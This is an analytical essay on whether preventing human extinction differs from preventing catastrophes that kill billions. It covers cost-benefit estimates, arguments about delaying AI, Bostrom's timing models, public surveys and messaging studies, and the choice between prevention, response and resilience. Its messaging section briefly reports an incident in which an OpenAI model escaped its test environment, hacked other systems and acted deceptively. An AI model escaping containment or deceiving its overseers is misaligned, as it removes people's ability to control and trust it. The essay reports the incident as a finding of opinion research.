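Both totals exceed the $400 billion cost. The paper's preferred assumptions are much more favourable. If the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than five times the costs. If each life is also valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, they are more than 20 times the costs. But a 0.5-point cut would remove over a quarter of the decade's risk, which is a lot to expect from a package that spends so little on AI.

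The conclusion is less secure if one values years of life instead of lives. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the cautious version yields $412 billion in benefits, which barely covers the cost. Counting only the 80% that goes to Americans now alive would reduce the benefits to about $330 billion, less than the cost of the whole package.

Most of the package may be worth funding even if it never prevents a catastrophe that kills half the population, let alone extinction. Shulman and Thornley cite one estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad happen once a century, cutting their yearly probability from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year, slightly more than the package's biological measures cost. This is the strongest part of their case because it relies on the record of past pandemics rather than on an estimate of how likely an unprecedented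 event is.

By the same rules, a government would pay no more than twice as much to prevent extinction as to prevent the death of half its people. With the cautious values, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $1.17 trillion to the United States, and the same cut in the risk of an event that kills half of all Americans is worth about $590 billion. But a country's losses may differ from the world's. If a nuclear war killed half of humanity but 90% of Americans, the US government would have almost as much reason to prevent it as to prevent extinction.

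### Passing the test and being the best buy

Lifland objects that this kind of argument sets a low standard for a philanthropist. A programme can be worth more to Americans than it costs and still save far fewer people than the same money would save elsewhere.

Spending $400 billion on the package to save 181,500 Americans comes to $2.2 million per life, well below the $7 million that the government would pay. The package also saves people in other countries. Cutting the risk of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected 5 million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. On the more optimistic assumption of a 0.5-point cut, the cost per life is $16,000, still more than three times GiveWell's 2022 figure.

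These figures are newer than Lifland's and much higher. Converting the estimates to a common price makes the disagreement clearer:

| Estimate | Cost of cutting the risk by 0.1 points | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, AI | $3 billion | $375 |
| Lifland, biological risk | $8 billion | $1,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, 0.5-point cut | $80 billion | $16,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, 0.1-point cut | $400 billion | $80,000 |
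| Lifland's starting point for biological risk | $833 billion | $104,000 |

Part of the gap arises because Lifland was looking for the best projects, while Shulman and Thornley were costing a broad national programme, whose best measures they expect to do much better than the average. They also deliberately chose low estimates of the benefits, since they only needed to show that the programme was worth funding. The highest estimate is still nearly 300 times the lowest. That spread is larger than the break-even ratio of 2 at *M* = 0 and most of the differences in probability between extinction and smaller catastrophes. Someone who counts only present people would usually learn more from a good estimate of what a particular project achieves than from a better forecast of either outcome.

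Lifland's objection has less force against Shulman and Thornley's actual proposal, because a government that declines to spend $400 billion on preventing catastrophes won't spend it on malaria nets instead. A philanthropist could pay for advocacy, which costs much less than the policy. If a $10 million campaign raised the chance of the package's adoption by one percentage point, it would save 50,000 lives in expectation at $200 each, not counting the government's spending. The one-point figure is invented, and nobody has shown that campaigns are this effective.

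Their approach also limits what a government should spend. A policy that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad could justify paying researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, and cutting pensions and medical care to fund this. Shulman and Thornley think voters would soon remove a government that tried this. They argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, which would fund only measures that cost no more than citizens would pay for them, would still reduce existential risk by almost as much.

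### The cost of delaying AI

The estimates so far count only the financial cost of prevention. Slowing down AI might also lead to deaths, if advanced AI would otherwise have produced life-saving medicines. MacAskill raised this problem in a 2022 comment on Alexander's post, warning that people who learned how important AI was, but did not care about future generations, might decide that the benefits to themselves outweighed the danger and try to speed up AI.

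Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, takes a similar position. He would accept a one-year delay to AI that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime of illnesses and ageing that AI might have cured.

Barnett set out the calculation in 2025, in an exchange with Nanda. If AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction and a ten-year pause would halve it, the pause would save 1% of 8.2 billion people, or 82 million lives in expectation. About 63 million people die each year, and the number should rise to 74 million by 2035. At an average of 68 million a year, a ten-year delay would result in 680 million deaths, more than eight times the number of lives it would save. Even a two-year pause with the same effect on the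 risk would result in 136 million deaths.

The figure of 680 million assumes that AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, which is far too optimistic. New treatments take years to test, manufacture and distribute, and medicine can't prevent every accident or murder. If AI would have prevented about 12% of those deaths, the pause would save as many lives as it lost. Barnett's conclusion therefore holds even under quite pessimistic assumptions about medicine, as long as the pause lowers the risk by only one percentage point.

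Delaying AI by a year would allow up to 68 million deaths that AI could have prevented, or 0.83% of the population. For someone who counts only present people, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.83 percentage points. If AI would prevent only half of these deaths, the threshold falls to about 0.4 points. The threshold is twice as high for a catastrophe that would kill half of humanity as for extinction, so a delay is harder to justify against a partial disaster.

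Nanda agreed that pausing is bad if future lives have no value and a pause lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year. But Nanda expected a notably larger reduction, and had offered 1% in 2022 only because it would be easy to defend. Nanda also doubted that the world would agree to a real pause without much stronger evidence of danger, and such evidence would make a pause more worthwhile.

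They also disagreed about how many people think only present lives count. Nanda thinks most people care about their descendants and legacy, and consider death in old age natural. Barnett replied that people would answer differently if someone reminded them that faster progress might save their own relatives. Age also matters, because someone likely to die within five years would have a great deal to lose from waiting, while Nanda, then in their mid-20s, had little to lose personally.

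Even a moderate concern for the future reverses Barnett's result. In his example, the pause causes 8.3 times as many deaths as it prevents, so it becomes worthwhile once preventing extinction is worth more than 8.3 times the lives of everyone alive. That requires an *M* of about 7.3, and many people who reject longtermism would accept a higher value.

Barnett argues that *M* should be small for AI in particular. Like MacAskill, he thinks that AI systems, unlike an asteroid, could build a civilisation after destroying humanity. He calls this "a catastrophe of replacement", terrible for the 8 billion people who would die but not for the long-term future. Someone who doubts that those systems would be conscious, or would care about anything worthwhile, can keep a large *M*.

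Barnett also doubts that delay would make AI much safer, arguing that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. That is a fair account of those technologies, but people could learn from their failures only because the failures did not kill everyone. Experience with deployed AI systems should help to correct ordinary faults, but it is a poor way to correct faults that appear only in a system powerful enough to prevent people from correcting them.

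### Models of when to build superintelligence

The economist Charles Jones has modelled the choice between AI's benefits and the risk of extinction. In such models, it matters whether AI makes people richer or makes them live longer. Extra money matters less the more people have, so even great wealth may not justify a small risk of death. Extra years of life can be compared more directly with the years that extinction would take away.

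In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for ordinary ageing, a condition that is fatal if untreated. Considering only people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

The reason is easiest to see in a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Let *p* be the chance that it kills everyone and *L* the number of years people could expect to live if it doesn't. With 32.5 years left on average, people gain expected years of life if

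(1 − *p*) × *L* > 32.5

If *L* is 65, they should accept any risk below 50%. If it is 325, the limit is 90%, and if it is a little over 1,000, about 97%. Bostrom's simplest model also gives a limit of about 97%, and one critic described it as a deal that kills 97% of people to extend the lives of the other 3%. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable. His more complex models allow for people valuing each additional year less than the one before and for safety improving over time.

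A high limit in this comparison doesn't mean that people should hurry. The alternative to building superintelligence now is usually to build it later, when it may be safer. If a year's wait means that 0.83% of people die, and they would each have had a 1 − *p* chance of surviving the launch, waiting is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than about

0.83 × (1 − *p*) percentage points

At a risk of 50%, a year's delay has to lower the risk by only about 0.4 percentage points. People lose less by waiting when the launch is more dangerous, because those who die during the delay would probably have died in the launch anyway.

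Bostrom's recommendation fits this reasoning. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This pause may be especially useful if researchers learn most about safety once they have the system to study.

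In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that he left out analysis from an impersonal point of view, which would aim to minimise existential risk. He doesn't claim to have found the best timing all things considered. A longtermist could accept every step of the model and still want to wait much longer, because they count each percentage point of extinction risk as 1 + *M* times as bad.

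The lives lost by delaying medical progress count against a pause in AI development, but much less against other ways of making AI safer. Nanda points out that most work in the field, such as safety research, better monitoring and cooperation with China, needn't delay medical progress for long. Preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic doesn't require delaying cures.

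## How the public judges the two outcomes and responds to messages about them

Public opinion limits how much governments can spend on preventing catastrophes and how many people a movement can recruit. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity than between that war and one that kills everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), surveying a total of 2,507 people from the British public, the US public and the Oxford student body.

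They adapted his three outcomes slightly, replacing "peace", which has pleasant associations, with "no catastrophe", and having the smaller catastrophe immediately kill 80% of people rather than 99% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and 100% dying last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

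Of the 257 British participants who saw this basic version, 213 gave the expected ranking, and only 50 of those found extinction uniquely bad. Other participants saw one of four altered versions:

- The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people.
- It makes people sterile instead of killing them.
- It kills people, but a short text reminds readers that survivors could recover and have a long future, while extinction would leave none.
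- It kills people, but unless everyone dies, humanity goes on to a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people given the basic version think mainly about the victims and neglect the long term. The zebra and sterilisation versions support the claim about victims, because people presumably feel less strongly about dead zebras or childless adults than about dead people. But the American sterilisation result falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), and in both countries most people still found the first step greater in the sterilisation version, where nobody died. The zebra result may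 also reflect that people value wild animals largely as members of a species.

The utopia version had the largest effect, but it changed several things at once. It stated that the future would be wonderful, that recovery from the smaller catastrophe was certain, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk on the British results, Schubert (2018) called this a very strong manipulation and doubted that a weaker one would persuade as many people.

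### What the answers imply about the value of the future

*M* is the value of the future, on a scale where the people now alive count as 1, and *r* is the chance of no recovery. In the basic version, the loss is 0.8 + *rM* in the first step and 0.2 + (1 − *r*)*M* in the second. If recovery is certain, the second loss is larger whenever *M* is above 0.6, so a person could find extinction uniquely bad while valuing all future generations at less than the people now alive. If *r* is 25%, *M* must be above 1.2 for the second loss to be larger.

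If the smaller catastrophe killed half of humanity and recovery were certain, any positive *M* would be enough to make extinction uniquely bad. More people would presumably find extinction uniquely bad when compared with a half-population catastrophe, so the 23% who found it so is probably too low for that comparison. But 23% of the British participants found the first step greater even in the utopia version, where recovery is certain. Either they gave a long and wonderful future very little weight, or they weren't weighing up the outcomes in this way.

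Pessimism may explain some of the answers. In a pilot study that Schubert described, people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present. In the published survey of 183 Americans, people expected it to be slightly better, and those who expected a better future also tended to think extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51). Schubert found the pessimism encouraging, because informing people about progress should be easier than changing a deep moral conviction. That reasoning depends on the pessimists being mistaken, and past growth in wealth and health can't establish that they are.

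The surveys reveal much less about attitudes to suffering. The catastrophe kills people immediately, and the basic version doesn't describe what happens to the survivors. Schubert told an audience member that the team hadn't considered a version that emphasised suffering. The design also excludes anyone who thinks it better for everyone to die at once than for a fifth of humanity to struggle on in misery, because they would not give the ranking required to reach the main question. About 17% of British participants were excluded from the basic version at this point, as were 34% of the Oxford students. Some of them may have held this view, though others may have misread the task.

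Among the Oxford students who remained, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 77% in the utopia version. The researchers also recruited 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause, mostly through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups. In this group, 24 of 28 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version, which didn't tell them the future would be good, and 35 of 37 (95%) did in the utopia version.

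### How likely extinction would have to be

People can think extinction would be terrible and still want governments to put other problems first. Coleman and colleagues asked participants how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, far above the median estimates of its actual likelihood, which were 5% and 15%. A 30% chance of extinction amounts to about 2.5 billion expected deaths, so by that measure the threshold is very high.

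Their answers also depend on how they are asked. In the first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Yet 71% of the same participants said the probability of extinction would have to be higher than their own estimate to justify that priority, so at least a third gave contradictory answers. When a second American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Opinions about extinction varied more than opinions about any other issue.

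Doubts about whether anyone can reduce the risk don't seem to explain the low ranking. In the first survey, 92% thought humanity could reduce it at least slightly. The median participant believed the world spent 2% of its income on this and wanted it to spend 11%. But Coleman and colleagues point out that someone can believe a risk is reducible in principle and still doubt that governments would find the right measures.

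Researchers tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants were initially asked how likely a risk that would kill everyone in a city of 1 million would have to be to become the top priority. They then answered the same question about extinction. The researchers expected the contrast to make people notice how much more is at stake when everyone could die. The city question lowered the median probability required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. All participants then compared preventing extinction with five other issues on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

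In the second experiment, half of 568 Americans received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, using examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Most learned the method, and 85% solved at least two of the three practice problems. But their priorities barely differed from those of the untrained group (−0.69 against −0.68), as did the probability of extinction they required to make it the top priority. The training did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction, from 12% to 5%. As a result, more of them thought extinction too unlikely to be the top priority, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

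Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, or that people couldn't apply the lesson to extinction. Their results give some reason to doubt the first explanation, because the untreated groups in the two experiments, who answered on the same scale two months apart, differed by 1.2 points on average. Participants in the first experiment had just read a scenario in which everyone dies, which may have made them more willing to prioritise preventing extinction. Coleman and colleagues didn't ask anyone to choose between preventing extinction and preventing a smaller catastrophe.

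### What such judgements can show

A survey can't settle how bad extinction would be, because most people could be wrong. Parfit predicted the majority's answer and rejected it. But philosophers often defend a view by appealing to what most people find plausible, and surveys can test whether people do find it plausible. Coleman and colleagues found that people thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average still considered the painless one bad. This supports R. N. Smart's assumption that most people would object to a theory that favours killing everyone painlessly. It also shows that the objection isn't limited to philosophers, though someone who holds such a theory can still reply that the public is mistaken.

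Moral judgements count for more if they survive reflection. The share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad more than doubled after a reminder that told them little they couldn't have worked out themselves. The original answers are therefore weak evidence that extinction is *not* uniquely bad, and Schubert and colleagues warn against treating them as people's "well-considered views". But the reminder mentioned only the long term, and a paragraph about hunger and grief among the survivors might have moved people the other way. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still found the first step greater.

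People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Careful thought may lead people to Parfit's view, as the researchers suggest, but high scorers may also differ in education or have met the argument before. Nearly everyone who works on existential risk holds this view too, but that is even weaker evidence for the effect of careful thought, because believing that extinction is uniquely bad is an obvious reason to choose that work, and many of these people have probably read Parfit.

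### Which messages people like

Along with their argument about priorities, Nanda and Alexander predicted that newcomers would accept the danger of extinction more readily than longtermism. There was little evidence on this in 2022. In a comment on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, MacAskill reported that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had found the two ideas about equally popular with educated members of the public. The three most successful messages were about (1) preparing for pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future, (2) the chance that one's children or grandchildren will face a disaster, and (3) a good future for later generations. A reply pointed out that the first two are mostly about risk. The names "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" both did better than "existential risk".

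Later tests favoured Nanda and Alexander, at least on longtermism. For Rethink Priorities' *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024), about 2,100 American adults rated either the names of several ideas, short descriptions of them, or both together. Longtermism did worst each time. About 1,200 British adults then rated named and described ideas from 1 to 7:

| Idea | Average rating |
|---|---|
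| AI safety | 6.00 |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 |
| Effective giving | 5.65 |
| Longtermism | 4.75 |

From these ratings, the researchers estimate that 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism, but only 51% would rate it above global catastrophic risk reduction. The second result matters more for the choice between the two outcomes. Campaigners who drop longtermism can talk about global catastrophic risks instead of extinction, because people like reducing those risks about as much as AI safety, and the category includes disasters that leave billions alive.

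In another of these studies, about 1,400 Americans saw either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause. For AI, the moderate description mentioned research and regulation to keep it safe, while the controversial one mentioned the extinction of humanity. The controversial descriptions were generally less popular, but mentioning the destruction of humanity made no obvious difference for pandemics, perhaps because COVID-19 had made such warnings seem less alarmist. The descriptions also differed in other ways, so the results don't show how much the word "extinction" itself mattered.

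The researchers asked users of Manifold, a prediction market, to predict six of the results, and the markets got four wrong, which is a good reason to distrust confident claims about which pitch works, including those made in 2022. The ratings also measure how much people like an idea, which may be a poor guide to whether they would donate or change careers for it. Participants read a description of longtermism that referred to a future "hundreds or thousands of years away", and a different description might have been rated higher.

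Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring action in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last overall, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

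The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their own experience. These explanations are guesses, because the test didn't measure any of them. With only three messages per theme, one weak message could also lower a theme's score, as happened with mental health. Still, the higher score for weapons suggests that some people find a familiar kind of mass death more motivating than an unfamiliar kind of extinction.

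Real events may make the unfamiliar danger easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 whose members turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In the first round, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second round, the researchers instead described an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. The participants, most of whom hadn't heard of the incident, then found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

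Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the incident, and only then raising the possibility of catastrophe. But the second script also changed in several other ways, and focus groups are too small and informal to show how much the incident contributed. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for regulation may not need to mention extinction.

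Longer arguments can have a different effect from short messages. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The event consisted of a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation that included counterarguments, and audience questions. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose by only 6 percentage points, and 54 people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from wide ranges and the median moved up by one range.

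Newcomers' estimates changed most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend an hour's discussion, there was no comparison group, and the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. But Nanda's pitch is aimed at people who might spend their careers on the problem, and they are more like this audience than like a random sample of voters.

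People also agree that extinction risk should be reduced more readily than they rank it above other problems. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of the American public agreed and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, mentioned by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems matter more, and climate change was a frequent example. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the statement, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did.

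### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called such warnings "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss present risks instead.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, others read five about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how serious they would be. The questions varied between experiments.

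Headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they slightly increased the belief that AI could cause such harms. In the second, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was close to statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. This drop did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Whatever they had read, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

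This is fairly good evidence that a few headlines don't make individual readers care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. But participants could express concern about everything, whereas newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show how talk of extinction affects institutions, funding or regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that attention to current harms in public debate and policy has held steady or grown alongside discussion of existential risk, and concludes that the charge of distraction is largely unsupported. That trend is reassuring, though attention to current harms might have grown faster without that discussion.

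These experiments also didn't test competition between extinction and a catastrophe that kills half the population. They set extinction against biased algorithms and lost jobs, which don't kill billions of people. They didn't test how reading that AI may kill everyone affects people's worry about nuclear war. Readers could become more worried, because both are frightening, or less worried, because nuclear war would leave survivors.

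### Objections to the pitch

MacAskill's main objection in 2022 was that people should promote their goals rather than the means that currently serve them. If campaigners tell people to eat less meat for their health, some will switch from beef to chicken, which means that more animals suffer. In the same way, he thought, people recruited by the fear of dying soon might stop helping the long-term future as soon as the two aims diverged. He described three ways this could happen:

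- AI might remain under human control but fix bad values in place permanently. Someone who has only learned to worry about extinction would overlook this danger.
- Recruits might come to favour faster AI because of what it could do for them.
- Progress in AI might slow, so that the near-term risk no longer seemed high. The recruits would then leave for other work, and the people who had raised the alarm would lose credibility.

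The third possibility looks less urgent now. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which Kestin and Soares describe as more than a decade ahead of forecasters' predictions. The second possibility describes Barnett's position fairly well, but that doesn't show that the pitch creates people who hold it. The first depends on how much of the future's value is at stake when everyone survives, and MacAskill thinks a great deal is.

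A commenter in the same discussion added that longtermists want to reduce the risk permanently, because a long future requires safety in every century, while someone who cares only about people alive today wants it low during those people's lifetimes. The two groups might disagree about long-term investments in international cooperation even if they agreed about the next 20 years.

Nanda replied that anyone who works on AI risk must accept the arguments about AI anyway, so starting with longtermism adds a second idea they have to accept. Nanda doubted that many people would accept the arguments about AI but choose other work because they didn't care about future generations. Nanda also wanted people who reject longtermism to feel welcome, and worried that talk of 10<sup>30</sup> future people would drive them away. And if AI transforms the world within 20 years, Nanda thought, spreading concern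 for the distant future may be too slow to matter much.

This reply, like Alexander's argument about poverty programmes, is weaker when the alternative is preventing a smaller catastrophe. A recruit who cares about billions of deaths can switch to that work without rejecting anything in the pitch.

Lifland objected to pitches that imply preventing extinction is the best way to help people now alive. He thought it unclear whether this is true, so such a pitch felt somewhat dishonest to him. This worried him most for people who might work on the problem directly, because they need sound reasons for what they do. He was less sure that it mattered as much for donors, and even less sure for policymakers.

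Alexander replied that normal people don't choose causes by comparing costs per life. He said they wouldn't need a calculation to choose between preventing the deaths of everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages. He added that his own concern rested on the simpler idea that human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Lifland answered that the pitch would be less dishonest if it included that idea, which Alexander's original post had left out.

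Lifland seems right about this. "Extra bad" means that *M* is above zero, and the pitch was supposed to work without that assumption. A pitch can include it without mentioning 10<sup>30</sup> people or using the word "longtermism". Lifland suggested introducing the near-term danger first, then explaining that part of the reason to prioritize it is that humanity could have a long future. He would compare this with the concern people already feel for later generations when they think about climate change. The answers people gave Coleman and colleagues suggest that listeners wouldn't find the idea strange. The loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations were among the reasons people endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad.

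A commenter on Alexander's post who teaches introductory courses in effective altruism presents the risk another way, as average deaths per year. Dividing the expected deaths over a century by 100 turns a 10% risk of extinction into about 7 million deaths a year, roughly 17 times the toll of malaria. With today's population and the illustrative risks of 1% and 10% used earlier, the same method gives 820,000 deaths a year for extinction and 4.1 million for the half-population catastrophe. Giving listeners both numbers would meet much of Lifland's objection.

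## Which projects help against both outcomes and which against only one

People who disagree about which outcome is worse may still want to fund the same work. A respirator that keeps out an engineered virus is useful whether the virus would have killed half of humanity or all of it. The disagreement affects what they fund only when a project helps much more against one outcome than the other.

### Preventing, containing and surviving a catastrophe

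Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild after a global catastrophe. Extinction happens only if all three fail, so its probability is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that the catastrophe starts, *g* the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

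Halving any of the three probabilities halves *p*. Funders should therefore favor the one their money can halve the most times, rather than the one it can lower by the most percentage points. A large asteroid impact, for example, would cause global damage almost at once, so *g* is close to 1 and hard to reduce. Deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies would be a better use of money. Cheap opportunities in any one layer eventually run out, so a funder with a large budget should usually support all three.

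This advice is only about extinction, and the layers look very different to someone who counts deaths. Suppose a global catastrophe has a 1% chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills half of humanity, after which the survivors recover. Ignoring deaths in disasters that stay local, the effects are:

| Change | Extinction risk removed | Expected deaths removed | Expected harm removed at *M* = 100 |
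|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention: *c* halved | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Response: *g* halved | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Resilience: *e* halved | 50% | 0.5% | 33% |

Longtermists and people who care only about the present generation can therefore agree on many prevention and response projects. They disagree mainly about resilience and which hazards to work on.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

Work against pandemics probably has the most overlap between the two goals. The wastewater network in Shulman and Thornley's package, for example, could detect a natural or an engineered pathogen without anyone knowing in advance what to look for. Early detection matters because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, finding an outbreak 30 days earlier means one sixty-fourth as many people have been infected when the response begins.

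Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports a four-part plan described in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026): protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that are harder for disease to spread in, detection systems that work for any pathogen, and rapid development of treatments and vaccines. Respirators for essential workers could also keep food, water and power available, which would make collapse less likely. Scharfman and Strahle warn in *Biosecurity Strategy* (2026) that AI is helping attackers faster than defenders, partly because physical defences take longer to build than software.

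Some pandemic work helps much more against one outcome than the other. A vaccine for a common natural virus could save many lives but be useless against a pathogen that someone designed to evade it. In an early post on its priorities, Open Philanthropy wrote that projects with visible short-term benefits might be easier to sustain, but also risked "losing sight of their long-run mission".

Measures to avoid nuclear war mainly save present lives. Shulman and Thornley list several, including taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert and giving international inspectors more capacity, though they note that experts disagree about their likely effects. On Ord's estimates, cutting the 5% chance of a full-scale war by a tenth would save 25 million lives in expectation if such a war killed 5 billion people, but would lower existential risk by only 0.01 percentage points. Cutting his 10% risk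 from AI by a tenth would lower existential risk by 1 percentage point, 100 times as much, but would save at most 82 million lives in expectation, about three times as many.

This is why Shulman and Thornley expect a government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations to move some money from nuclear war to AI and pandemics. But they add that a nuclear war could leave humanity more vulnerable to later catastrophes. Beckstead's case for working on both kinds of event rests partly on the same concern. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate it with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Humanity might likewise survive either of two catastrophes alone but not both in quick succession.

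ÓhÉigeartaigh makes the related argument that a civilisation able to avoid or handle nuclear wars and pandemics would have more resources, foresight and ability to cooperate when it faced a threat of extinction. That seems likely, but nobody has measured how large the benefit is.

### Emergency food and refuges

Emergency food production is a form of resilience that could save billions of people alive today. In the worst nuclear winter that climate modellers have simulated, about 5.3 billion people run out of food. If better plans fed a tenth of them, 530 million more people would survive. If the chance of a war that severe is 5%, such plans would save about 27 million lives in expectation, slightly more than cutting the chance of war by a tenth would. They would also prevent a great deal of starvation, a main source of short-term suffering in such a catastrophe.

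Food projects probably have little direct effect on the risk of extinction, because some people would find food anyway. They could have a larger effect on *r*, the chance of no recovery, since well-fed survivors have less reason to fight and a better chance of keeping their institutions. Open Philanthropy looked briefly at food security in its early years and found no consensus on which projects were promising. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, found none resilient to every kind. Self-sufficiency in food was among the most common advantages, but even Australia, which did well in the widest range of scenarios, would need trade and international cooperation.

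Refuges are large, well-supplied shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. A refuge for 10,000 people would protect about one person in 820,000. If it alone prevented extinction, someone who gave future generations no value would count 10,000 lives saved, while someone who valued the future as much as the lives of everyone now alive (*M* = 1) would add the equivalent of 8.2 billion lives. Refuges therefore appeal mostly to people who care whether future generations exist, even if they don't expect trillions of descendants.

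A refuge would make little difference after a catastrophe that killed half the population, because billions of people would still be alive outside it. Its benefit may be small even against extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Beckstead's argument that isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide much of the same protection. People in a refuge might survive a pandemic or several years of failed harvests, but a hostile AI could search for them.

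Refuges do so little for present people that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending almost nothing on them, so Shulman and Thornley classify them separately as pure longtermist goods. They propose also counting what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, and cite a precedent in which the US Department of Justice considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on these goods, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges.

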